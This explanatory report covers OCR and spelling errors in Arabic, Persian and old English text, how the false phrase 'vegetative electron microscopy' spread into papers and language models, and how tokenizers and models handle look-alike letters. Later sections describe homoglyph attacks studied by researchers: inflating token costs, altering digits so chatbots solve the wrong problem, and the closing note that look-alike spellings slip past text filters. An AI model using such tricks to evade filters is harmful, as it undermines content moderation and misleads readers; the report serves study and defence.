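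The recogniser needed about 150,000 characters of training text to get its character error rate below 10% on modern Arabic handwriting, but only about 34,000 for English. One reason is that Arabic letters change shape depending on their position in a word. The Arabic dataset contained 82 letter shapes and the English one 50, even with capitals counted separately, so each Arabic shape appeared less often.

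Similar letters also cause errors in Latin script. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) attributes 41.2% of the 314 errors in a fairly small test to them. The most common mistake was reading a capital I as 1, l or a vertical bar. This often produces an obvious error such as "1n", but other confusions produce real words. If r and n run together, "modern" becomes "modem". In English books from before about 1800, the long s (ſ) looks like an f without its full crossbar, so software can read ſame ("same") as "fame" and ſight ("sight") as "fight".

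### Errors in the correct answers

Recognisers are trained on and scored against human transcriptions, but these contain errors too. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues developed a method called CER-HV to find them. A neural network tends to learn the correct examples first and memorise the faulty ones later. They therefore trained a recogniser on a dataset, stopped when it no longer improved on separate test lines, and compared its output with the human transcription of each line. A person then checked every line with a character error rate (CER) above 25%.

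They applied this to six datasets of Arabic-script handwriting. About 9% of the test lines were faulty in both Muharaf and Ajami, a West African dataset, compared with 1.3% or less in the other four. In the three datasets with enough flagged lines to calculate it, 68% to 90% of the 50 most suspicious lines were faulty. The rest were correct but hard to read.

Few of these faults involved similar spellings. Of the 1,431 faulty training lines in Muharaf, 998 contained another script or only numbers, and just 42 had a wrong transcription. CER-HV is also poorly suited to finding a single wrong dot, because one wrong letter in a line of 50 characters gives a CER of 2%, far below the 25% threshold.

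Removing the faulty lines reduced the character error rate (CER) on Muharaf from 10.1% to 8.3%. Cleaning the test lines accounted for 1.64 of the 1.85 points, so the recogniser had been more accurate than its original score indicated. Removing faulty training lines helped more on Ajami, where it reduced the CER from 9.4% to 8.8% after the test lines had been cleaned.

### Arabic benchmarks

Nacar, Al-Habashi and colleagues (2025), in *SARD*, generated pages from existing text, which avoided both damaged scans and faulty transcriptions. Their dataset has 843,622 clean images of book pages, with 690 million words in ten fonts. They tested recognisers on 200 pages per font. KITAB-Bench, by Heakl and colleagues, is more varied, with 8,809 samples, of which 3,760 test plain text recognition on print, handwriting and photographed signs. Farazi and colleagues later ran some recognisers on both datasets.

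| Benchmark | Tested in | Recogniser | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | 2025 | Mistral OCR | 5.1% | 22.5% |
| SARD | 2025 | Qari-OCR v0.2 | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| SARD | 2025 | Tesseract | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| SARD | 2026 | Tesseract | 4.7% | 24.4% |
| SARD | 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| KITAB-Bench | 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 32% |
| KITAB-Bench | 2025 | GPT-4o | 31% | 55% |
| KITAB-Bench | 2025 | Tesseract | 54% | 84% |
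| KITAB-Bench | 2026 | Tesseract | 40.2% | 77.3% |
| KITAB-Bench | 2026 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 57.5% |

The SARD results show that text recognition gets many words wrong even on clean pages. Mistral OCR's character error rate (CER) was a third of Qari-OCR's, but its word error rate was slightly higher, presumably because its errors were spread over more words. Mistral's CER also varied by font, with 1.1% in one font and 7.9% in another. These figures don't count dot errors separately.

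Differences between the two years don't measure progress. Tesseract's CER on SARD was 16.2% in one test and 4.7% in the other, but the tests used different samples, and Farazi and colleagues ignored vowel signs. Settings can matter even more than the choice of model. When Farazi and colleagues limited Qwen's output to 512 tokens, the model stopped before the end of long pages and its CER on SARD was 36.3%, compared with 3.8% at a limit of 2,048. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

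Old print is harder to recognize than clean pages. On 199 pages from aged Arabic books, Tesseract had a character error rate of 33.1%, and Fanar-2, a vision-language model adapted to Arabic, had a rate of 19.2%. Many of the books that libraries have scanned are more like these than like the pages of SARD.

### Recognised text in training corpora

Developers of language models want text from books and PDF files because it covers subjects that ordinary web pages treat less thoroughly. Many PDFs contain their text as characters, which a program can copy directly, but scans need OCR. FinePDFs, a public corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, includes both kinds. Its classifier sends each document either to a program that extracts the embedded text or to an OCR model, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that 368.8 million of 1.29 billion files (29%)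 went to OCR. Their share of the text may differ, because PDFs vary enormously in length.

Other developers run OCR on PDFs even for their main training data. The training mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, included 805 billion tokens that olmOCR extracted from academic PDFs, or 13.6% of the total. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), developers processed tens of millions of PDFs with DeepSeek-OCR and MinerU. Versions of olmOCR and DeepSeek-OCR were among the models that often produced real words when they misread old Arabic books. These models surely make far fewer mistakes on modern English papers, but the mistakes that remain may be just as hard to spot.

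Old OCR text can stay in circulation long after the software has improved. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes training a Slovene model, for which the researchers found so many flaws in a collection of older PDFs that they ran OCR on it again with modern tools.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, nearly all from scans. Its developers searched for four signs of damage: a stray symbol inside a word, a digit joined to a letter, a capital after a lowercase letter, and a word of four or more letters without a vowel. They found at least one of these in 1.83% of the scanned words and in 0.26% of words from a carefully transcribed collection. They took the difference, 1.57%, as the true rate of corruption, which comes to about 49 million words. The real number must be higher, because a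 word misread as another Polish word shows none of these signs.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a model trained to mark individual OCR errors, using about 1,000 documents in which people had labelled them. Unlike a search for odd characters, such a model can use a word's context, but it is slower and so harder to apply to a very large corpus.

Training on OCR text can make a language model much worse. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports controlled experiments in which a model trained on standard OCR text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search patterns raised this to 70%.

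Search patterns can remove stray symbols and broken lines, but they can't detect when "modem" should be "modern". The large improvement therefore suggests that visible garbage caused most of the harm. Real-word errors may explain part of the remaining gap, along with missing passages, text in the wrong order and garbage that the patterns missed. The experiments didn't separate these causes, so they don't show how much harm real-word errors cause alone.

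## How translation carries a spelling error across languages: "vegetative electron microscopy"

A Persian reader who sees رویشی ("vegetative") in the name of a microscope can guess that the right word is روبشی ("scanning"), because the two look almost the same. Translation into English removes that clue, because turning "scanning" into "vegetative" takes nine single-letter changes.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" isn't a real technique, but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen papers, and some language models have learned it. A bad scan, a translation error, language models and copying between papers may all have contributed.

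### From one dot to a different word

Persian puts adjectives after the noun, so the words for "scanning electron microscope" come in the order "microscope, electron, scanning", and a translator has to reverse them. If a spelling error has changed the last word to رویشی, the translator sees an ordinary adjective, which biologists use in رشد رویشی, "vegetative growth". The translator then puts its usual English equivalent, "vegetative", at the front of the phrase, where "scanning" should be. The result is grammatical, and a spell checker accepts every word.

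The mistake with the dot can happen at several points. On the standard Persian keyboard, ی and ب are next to each other, so a typist can easily hit the wrong key. OCR software can misread the letter in a scanned article, and a human translator can misread a Persian text that is correct. The English is the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from it where the mistake happened.

Translators can also correct the error. Someone who knows microscopes would write "scanning" regardless of the dot. A translation program has to balance fidelity to the source against what is likely in the target language, and "scanning electron microscope" is much more likely in English. A good program may therefore correct the error without flagging it, while one that stays closer to the Persian will write "vegetative".

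Encoding variants usually disappear in translation. A person who reads روبشي, with an Arabic yeh at the end, translates it as "scanning". A program that doesn't merge the two forms of yeh may have trouble with the unfamiliar string, but if it translates the word correctly, the English is the same for either form.

The same thing can happen between any two languages. If OCR software reads the old English spelling ſight ("sight") as "fight", a French translation may have "combat" instead of "vue". To work out what went wrong, a French reader would have to translate the word back into English and know about the long s.

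### From a 1959 article to 22 papers

In bacteriology, a vegetative cell is a growing cell, as opposed to a dormant spore. The left column of a 1959 article by Strange discusses the walls of such cells, and the word "vegetative" there is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right column. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that a program had read across the gap between the columns and joined the words. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* described his theory in February 2025.

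Snoswell and colleagues found the problem in two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Search engines evidently indexed the merged text, since Retraction Watch (2025) noted that a Google search for the phrase returned the 1959 article.

The next uses that Snoswell and colleagues describe are in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Journals that publish in Persian often print these parts in English for foreign readers, so somebody has to translate them.

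A Retraction Watch reader pointed out another example in a 2020 abstract on an Iranian journal's website. A second reader said the phrase was on the web page but not in the article's PDF. If so, somebody may have prepared the two English versions separately. A corpus could then contain the error even if the PDF was correct, because web crawls consist mostly of web pages.

The phrase attracted attention only after it appeared in a 2022 paper on breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater. That November, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus commented on it on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. He also told Magazinov, who searched Google Scholar and found several more papers, most with authors from Iran. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers.

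The translation explanation became widely known after the first Retraction Watch report, when readers noticed how similar the two Persian words are. In March 2025, the site published a follow-up, *Was nonsense 'vegetative electron microscopy' phrase a Farsi typo?* (Farsi is another name for Persian.)

### Corrections, a retraction and a defence

Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, but the odd phrase was only a small part of the reason. According to Retraction Watch, the publisher had investigated a group of articles and listed concerns such as compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". The paper also matched a Persian-language advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship.

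MDPI, another publisher, kept a different paper and corrected "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy". The correction is evidence about the origin of the phrase because it confirms which technique that paper should have named.

Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues used the phrase in *Agricultural wastes* (2024), a review of ways to obtain cellulose. Elsevier at first defended the wording, telling Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures".

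That reading doesn't fit the sentence. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, pointed out that the review was summarising a 2011 study of cellulose that bacteria had produced from date syrup. Bacterial cellulose isn't a plant structure, and another commenter reported that the study had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier later issued a correction, as Snoswell and colleagues reported.

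### What the language model tests show

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models short passages from the 1950s articles and examined the continuations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and the researchers calculated that these continuations were 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error.

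Suppose a test passage ends with "what happens to the vegetative". The printed article continues with "cell wall", and a model with a general knowledge of bacteriology should predict the same. If a model continues with "electron microscopy" instead, it has probably seen "vegetative electron microscopy" before. The test is weaker if the passage mentions electron microscopes, because the model may be combining words from the passage.

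The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* explains that they could draw this conclusion because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3. The developers of many newer models don't publish such details.

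Common Crawl is a plausible source, but the comparison can't rule out others. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books and on more pages linked from Reddit than it had used for GPT-2. GPT-3 is also much larger, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. Larger models memorize more of the rare phrases in their training data, so GPT-2 could have been trained on this one without memorizing it. BERT is even harder to compare because its developers trained it to fill in missing words rather than continue a text.

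The tests also don't show which document the phrase came from. The Common Crawl data for GPT-3 covered 2016 to 2019, so it could have included the scanned articles, the 2017 paper and perhaps the one from 2019. Passages from the 1950s articles triggered the phrase, which is some evidence that it came from the scans. But a model that had learned it from an Iranian abstract might also produce it when a passage mentioned vegetative cells and microscopes.

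The tests support one part of Magazinov's theory, that language models learned the phrase, although Freethink writes that they "seemingly" proved the theory. They don't show his other suggestion, that a model then put the phrase into machine-generated text, which other papers plagiarised. The models in the tests completed a passage from 1959, which is very different from writing a new paper on materials or wastewater, where "scanning electron microscopy" is the normal term and is far more common in the training data. To test the second part, researchers would have to ask the models of the time to write or translate typical methods sections and count how often "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared.

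Searching the training data itself would give better evidence, because the words around each match would help identify its source. A merged scan would have broken sentences about bacteria on both sides, while a mistranslated abstract would mention samples and instruments. But Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes, and Snoswell and colleagues note that few researchers outside large technology companies have the computing resources to work with it.

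Testing the newest models would reveal little about the error's origin, because they may have learned the phrase from the many articles published about it since 2025. A model that completes the phrase may also be able to identify it as nonsense.

### Which explanation fits the papers

GPT-3 can't be the original source, because the phrase appeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and didn't complete the phrase in the tests. Something else must have put the phrase into the first Iranian papers.

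A translation error is the best explanation for these papers because it accounts for why most of them have authors from Iran and why the phrase appears where "scanning electron microscopy" belongs. A reader of Language Hat found further support in papers with phrases such as "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM) (PHILIPS model, XL-30)". The S in SEM stands for "scanning", and the Philips XL-30 is a scanning electron microscope. Persian authors often use the English abbreviation, which a translation program can copy unchanged while mistranslating the full name.

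The similarity between the two Persian words shows how the error could have happened, but without the Persian text we can't tell whether it happened that way in a particular paper. If the Persian version of the 2017 or 2019 paper has رویشی instead of روبشی, the mistake was there before translation. If it has the correct word, the translator probably misread it, or the English phrase came from somewhere else.

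Machine translation can also produce strange English phrases when the source contains no spelling error. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch gave the example of the Chinese slogan 立德树人, "to cultivate morality and educate people", which sometimes comes out as "Khalid ents". The first two characters also end the usual Chinese spelling of Khalid, and the last two can mean "tree people". This example is only an anecdote, and it doesn't involve similar letters.

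The merged columns alone explain much less, because a meaningless phrase from a digitised article on bacteria would have had to end up in the 2017 paper as the name of a standard instrument. A scan and a translation could plausibly have produced the same phrase independently. Bacteriologists in the 1950s often wrote about both vegetative cells and electron microscopy, so the words had many chances to end up side by side. The Persian slip is also easy to make and could have happened more than once.

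Copying probably explains some of the later papers. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, a 2025 paper on visualization research, describes how companies that sell fake papers, known as paper mills, copy existing text and paraphrase it with software to avoid plagiarism checks. The paraphrasing produces "tortured phrases" such as "herbal Language Processing" for "Natural Language Processing". The advertisement for the ibuprofen paper suggests that at least one of the papers with "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a paper mill.

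Paraphrasing software is a less convincing source for the phrase, because "vegetative" isn't a synonym for "scanning" in the way that "herbal" can be for "natural" in some contexts. One reader of Language Hat wondered whether the original was "low-energy electron microscopy". "Vegetative" is a more plausible bad synonym for "low-energy", but this explanation conflicts with MDPI's correction and with the papers that have "SEM" next to the phrase.

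Researchers could compare the sentences around the phrase to distinguish copying from repeated translation errors. Long identical passages would suggest copying. If the papers shared only the wrong term, separate translation errors would be more likely, although authors can also pick up a single term from a paper they have read.

Language models could have contributed from 2020 onwards. *Tortured phrases* (2021) raised the possibility that journals were publishing text from advanced language models more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. "Vegetative electron microscopy" became more common in the 2020s, which language models could explain, but so could growing use of translation software or more copying. One reader of Language Hat objected that language models favour common phrases over ones they have seen only once. The tests found exceptions, but only for passages from the articles where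 the columns had merged.

Several of these causes could also work together. Another Language Hat reader imagined a translator who sees رویشی, doubts that "vegetative electron microscopy" can be right and searches for it online. The 1959 article comes up, and the translator, in a hurry, accepts the phrase without looking at the page. A language model that had learned the phrase might similarly be less likely to correct it in a translation. Both scenarios are plausible, but no one has shown that either happened with any particular paper.

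The origin of the phrase matters for how people treat authors who use it. The Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles every week for signs of fraud, now flags the phrase. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* argues that tortured phrases don't come from weak English, because researchers know the terms of their own field. That argument is good for people who write in English themselves, but it doesn't cover authors who rely on a translator and never check the result. The phrase is a good reason to look at a paper more closely, but on its own it is weak evidence of fraud or AI-written text.

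### After the error reaches a corpus

Web crawlers collect translated pages along with everything else. Many machine-translated pages aren't labeled as such, so a developer who wants to exclude them has to detect them from the text. A single wrong adjective in an otherwise fluent abstract provides very little evidence of machine translation.

A journal's correction doesn't change the copies that crawlers have already collected. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a developer could filter out every text containing "vegetative electron microscopy", but this would also remove articles that explain the mistake. Such a filter would also work only for errors that somebody had already found. If a model has learned the phrase and its output is used to train another model, the error can spread further without another spelling error in Persian.

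## What a language model makes of look-alike letters

When "vegetative" replaces "scanning" in an English text, a language model receives an ordinary word. A look-alike letter from another script, however, produces an unusual sequence of tokens, even though readers notice nothing. Whether the model still understands the word depends on what it has learned about such sequences and how clearly the rest of the sentence indicates the word.

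### From letters to tokens

Most web pages use UTF-8, a standard that stores each code point as one to four bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. Latin a takes one byte, 61, while Cyrillic а takes two, D0 B0.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to cut text into tokens. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, this method splits a corpus into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. To process new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

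OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, including one for "doctor". Altıntaş and colleagues report that it splits the typo "doctro" into two tokens, "doct" and "ro". If the second o in "doctor" is Cyrillic, with the bytes D0 BE, the tokenizer can still form "doct", and it can merge the two bytes into a Cyrillic о, which is very common in Russian. But it is unlikely to have a token that joins a Cyrillic о to a Latin t or r, because little text contains that combination. Without such a token, the word takes at least three tokens, for example "doct", "о" and "r".

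The table compares this with ByT5, a tokenizer that does no merging and uses one token for each byte.

| Spelling | GPT-4o tokens | ByT5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 6 |
| doctro | 2 | 6 |
| doctоr, with a Cyrillic о | at least 3 | 7 |

The altered word is only slightly longer in ByT5's input, with five of its six letters unchanged, but GPT-4o's input no longer contains the word's usual token.

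Altıntaş and colleagues measured the effect on their 14 small models with different tokenizers. The English part of the test uses 40 easy questions, such as how many days there are in a week. When look-alikes from other scripts replaced some of the Latin letters, the models lost 11% of their accuracy on average. The loss was 6% with ByT5's tokenizer, 14% with GPT-4o's and 28% with the tokenizer of Aya, a multilingual model. With so few questions, these differences between tokenizers are uncertain.

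The models lost far more, 43%, on Persian questions typed on an Arabic keyboard. Some of that loss probably comes from real changes of letter, because a standard Arabic keyboard has no keys for four Persian consonants, including p and g, so typists have to use other letters.

### What a model learns about a foreign letter

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. If an altered spelling of "doctor" often appears near "patient" and "hospital", a model can learn to treat the tokens in that spelling much like the normal word.

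A model may not need to see that exact spelling. *Broken Tokens?* found that language models cope well when ordinary text is cut in unusual places, for example when "cat" is cut into "c" and "at". *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites a possible explanation by Yang and colleagues, who studied text cut into single characters. They argue that a model's early layers reconstruct the usual word from the fragments. A look-alike letter makes this harder, because one of the fragments is then a different character with its own associations.

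Those associations come from the texts in which the character is common. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, showed how strong they could be in the image generators of the time. They gave DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine", then replaced the Latin A with a Greek capital alpha. The original prompt produced cities in various styles, but the altered one produced Greek architecture, and two images looked like Athens. When they used the Scandinavian letter Å instead, the cities were by the water. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the o in "of" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike changed the women's facial features, clothing and jewellery to match cultural stereotypes.

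DALL-E 2 produced only four images per prompt, and users couldn't set its random starting point, so some of the differences could be chance. Struppek and colleagues therefore also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, where they could generate images with and without the foreign letter from the same starting point. They made ten images for each of 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects. A second program measured how well each image matched a description that named the culture. All five look-alikes of o moved the images towards the expected culture, though the Cyrillic one did so less than the others.

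The researchers traced the effect to CLIP, the text encoder in both systems, which turns a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the image generator. CLIP's embeddings grouped characters by script. When the researchers took the difference between the embeddings of Korean and Latin characters and added it to the embedding of an English prompt with no Korean characters, the images changed in the same way.

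They also measured how closely CLIP associated the characters of five scripts with words for the matching cultures. The effect was statistically significant for all five, at between 1.1 and 1.9 standard deviations. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant effect. A likely reason is that Greek letters appear in a mostly English corpus mainly where the subject is Greece, while a multilingual corpus has them in texts on all subjects. This comparison used embeddings, so it is only indirect evidence about the images that a generator with the multilingual encoder would produce.

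A letter can also be used in several cultures. The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2's images look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

Struppek and colleagues removed most of the bias with a little extra training. They took ordinary English prompts, replaced an o with one of the five look-alikes, and trained the encoder to give both versions the same embedding. After 500 training steps, the five letters had almost no cultural effect, and image quality had barely changed. So a model can learn that two characters are interchangeable if its training includes enough examples of both in the same place.

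These results may not apply to newer image generators, which often rewrite a prompt before using it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 with 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. It found that the rewriting itself added cultural stereotypes, especially for non-Western settings, but it didn't test look-alike letters. Rewriting could remove a stray Greek letter by spelling the word normally, or turn the letter into an explicit mention of Greece.

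### How well recent models read altered text

Large language models were trained on far more text with unusual characters than the small models in the tokenizer comparison. In the February 2026 blog post *The new DDoS*, paultendo reported tests with more than 130 requests to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He works alone and promotes his own tool for filtering such characters.

He wrote three test documents: a software licence, a consulting contract and instructions for a patient leaving hospital after a heart attack. He then replaced letters with look-alikes and asked the models to summarise the clauses and list the risks. His main results come from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found only 10 of the 23 clauses and terms he checked for even in the unaltered text, so its results are of little use for judging the effect of the look-alikes.

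GPT-5.2 and Sonnet still found all 23 with three or twelve altered words. Sonnet's score for naming specific risks fell from 26.2 out of 30 to 22.0 with three altered words but was 28.0 with twelve, so the drop was probably due to chance.

A harder test altered words such as "not", which reverse the meaning of a clause. The consulting contract said that the consultant's liability "shall not be limited" to the fees paid, so a model that missed "not" would report the opposite. Both models interpreted this clause correctly in all five runs, and in all three runs of a version in which look-alikes replaced about 57% of the lowercase letters. They also interpreted all 28 uses of "not" in the medical instructions correctly.

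The altered text did use more tokens:

| Version of the consulting contract | GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 881 | 975 |
| 16 words altered | 961 | 1,070 |
| About 57% of lowercase letters altered | 4,567 | 5,209 |

For GPT-5.2, the 16 altered words added 80 tokens, or five per word. The heavily altered version needed more than five times as many tokens as the original with either model. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so paultendo warns that somebody could raise a document service's costs by submitting such files. The whole bill would rise less than fivefold, though, because the service also pays for the model's answer, which needn't get any longer.

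paultendo thinks the unaltered letters around each replacement let the models work out the words. Even his most heavily altered version kept twelve lowercase letters, including a, e and o, as well as all the capitals. But the models also seem to know which letters look alike. When he asked GPT-5.2 whether the document contained unusual characters, it identified all 13 kinds of replacement. It never mentioned them while reviewing the contract, whereas Sonnet pointed them out in four of five reviews.

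The tests covered only three documents. Each version had three to five runs, but at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same every time, so the repetitions add little evidence. Many of the replacement letters also look identical to the originals only in particular fonts. For example, the ŧ that replaced t has an extra stroke in most fonts, which a careful reader would notice.

A different kind of test produced many more failures. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop students from having chatbots do their homework. Replacing letters in a textbook problem didn't work alone. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer one well-known question even after the researchers altered nearly every character and made the text hard for people to read.

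The researchers then altered numbers instead. They asked the chatbots to identify look-alikes of a digit and chose one that people could read but the chatbots couldn't. If a problem contained no suitable number, they added one. One standard exercise is to prove a result about the product of a rational number x and an irrational number y. The researchers changed x to 7x and replaced the 7 with a look-alike, and ChatGPT gave the proof for x alone. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a look-alike of 6, and Gemini solved the familiar version with 8 gallons.

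Alexander and colleagues report that they could make both chatbots fail on all 69 problems without pictures, after an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini. They don't name the model versions, and they tried Claude on only a few problems. (The captions of their charts give the number of problems as 164, which includes those with pictures.)

The researchers kept trying until a chatbot failed, so a success rate of 100% doesn't show how often an altered digit causes an error. The lowest number of altered characters was zero for both chatbots, so some failures apparently occurred without any look-alikes. To isolate the effect of the characters, the researchers would have to give the chatbots the same reworded problems with ordinary digits.

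Still, the examples show why digits are more vulnerable than words. A reader can guess the missing word in "shall ___ be limited", but nothing in the jug problem shows that its first number should be 6. The chatbots filled the gap with the number from the textbook.

More replacements sometimes did less harm. The researchers took the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and replaced the 1 in every numerator with the same look-alike of 7. ChatGPT misread the symbol as π each time, so its method of adding the fractions was still right. When only the first fraction had the look-alike, ChatGPT assumed the symbol was a display error and solved the original problem.

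### Training on Arabic without dots

Consistency also matters for the dots on Arabic letters. Some people leave them out on social media to avoid moderation, and readers can usually still understand the text. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad tested whether language models that had never seen dots could also understand dotless text. They removed the dots from several corpora and trained small models from scratch on both versions.

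Removing the dots from a combined corpus of 376 million words reduced the number of different words from 2.74 million to 1.87 million. But many of the merged words were rare, so readers lose less information than one might expect from these numbers.

Entropy measures how uncertain the next word is when you know only how often each word occurs. If p(w) is the fraction of words in the text that are w, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For this corpus, H was 13.60 bits per word with dots and 13.26 without.

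A dotted word always turns into the same dotless word, so the 0.34-bit difference is the average uncertainty about which dotted word a dotless word came from. That is about a third of the uncertainty of a coin toss, even before a reader looks at the rest of the sentence.

The models performed similarly on seven tasks. For example, accuracy at labelling parts of speech was 94.4% with dots and 93.4% without. When the tokenizer split words into parts, translation into English scored 31.5 BLEU with dots and 29.8 without. But dotless text did better when each word was one token, scoring 27.1 against 25.9.

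Al-Shaibani and Ahmad also trained a network to put the dots back. It got 4.7% of the words in Wikipedia text wrong, mainly names, other rare words, and words that can be dotted in several ways. In these cases, context helps least or the network has seen few examples.

The models might have succeeded because letters with the same base shape have something else in common. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), two of whom also wrote the earlier study, tested this in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness* by grouping the letters at random. Standard dotless text reduces the 29 characters in their corpus to 19 shapes, and the random groupings used the same 19. One grouping merged alef (ا), teh (ت) and lam (ل), which look quite different and are all very common.

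The researchers generated 2,000 groupings and calculated the entropy of the resulting text by word, then did the same by character. They kept the groupings with the highest and lowest entropy from each set. The table compares models trained with these four groupings to models trained on ordinary and dotless Arabic. Higher is better in every row except perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text.

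| Task | With dots | Without dots | Four random groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (perplexity) | 191.0 | 201.3 | 200.3–207.4 |
| Poetic metre (accuracy) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 92.7–95.5% |
| Positive or negative review (accuracy) | 75.9% | 76.0% | 74.6–76.8% |
| News topic (accuracy) | 97.1% | 97.3% | 97.6–98.0% |
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 94.1% | 93.8% | 92.7–94.0% |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 30.8 | 29.0 | 28.1–30.2 |

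Grouping letters by their real base shapes had no clear advantage. On poetic metre, parts of speech and translation, the two high-entropy groupings did slightly better than standard dotless text, and the two low-entropy ones did slightly worse. Low-entropy groupings merge more of the common letters and so remove more information. Performance therefore depends on how many words become hard to tell apart, and whether the merged letters look similar to people makes no difference to a model.

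Small differences in the table may be chance, because Alomari and colleagues give only one score for each combination. The perplexities are also hard to compare, since each model had a different vocabulary. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to test large language models. Large models would probably adapt too if all their training text used the same grouping, but a model trained on dotted Arabic hasn't been prepared for dotless text in this way.

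### Why a single wrong dot is different

Dotless text contains less information, but it isn't misleading. In a dotless corpus, روبشی ("scanning") and رویشی ("vegetative") are always the same string, and a model trained on it can learn to use the surrounding words to determine which meaning applies. In ordinary Persian text, the dots normally show which word is meant, so a model learns to rely on them, and a wrong dot gives it false evidence.

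Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that in sentences about microscopes, writers mean "scanning" 9,999 times for every time they mean "vegetative", and that one word in 1,000 has a wrong dot that turns either word into the other. Without dots, the odds in favour of "scanning" are 9,999 to 1. If the text has رویشی, the odds depend on how often each meaning would produce that spelling:

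- "Scanning" with a wrong dot: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- "Vegetative" with the correct dots: 1 × 0.999 ≈ 1

The odds are now only about 10 to 1. In a sentence where both meanings are equally likely, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 if the text had no dots, but the wrong dot makes "vegetative" about 1,000 times as likely as "scanning". A model would then have good reason to read the word as it is spelled, even though that reading would be wrong in this case.

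A Cyrillic letter in an English word doesn't have this effect, because the altered spelling isn't the normal form of another word. The letter also breaks the word into unusual tokens, which are a sign that something is wrong. A wrong dot produces the normal form of another word, usually with common tokens.

English has the same problem with real-word errors. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days, six of their 14 models got it wrong, even though each word has its own token. This is only one question, and larger models would probably answer it correctly. But it shows that a model can fail on a wrong word even when none of the tokens are unusual.

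During training, a model learns to predict the text as written, even when the writer meant something else, so a sentence with رویشی ("vegetative") in the name of a microscope makes that word slightly more likely in that position. Thousands of correct examples outweigh the error in a common phrase, but when a technical term appears only a few times in the corpus, one misspelling can be a large share of the examples the model learns from.

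## How look-alike spellings get past text filters

When a word contains a letter from another alphabet, a large language model can often work out the word from its other letters and the rest of the sentence. Many text filters are much simpler, and some only compare strings. A changed character can therefore hide a word from a filter while people still read it easily.

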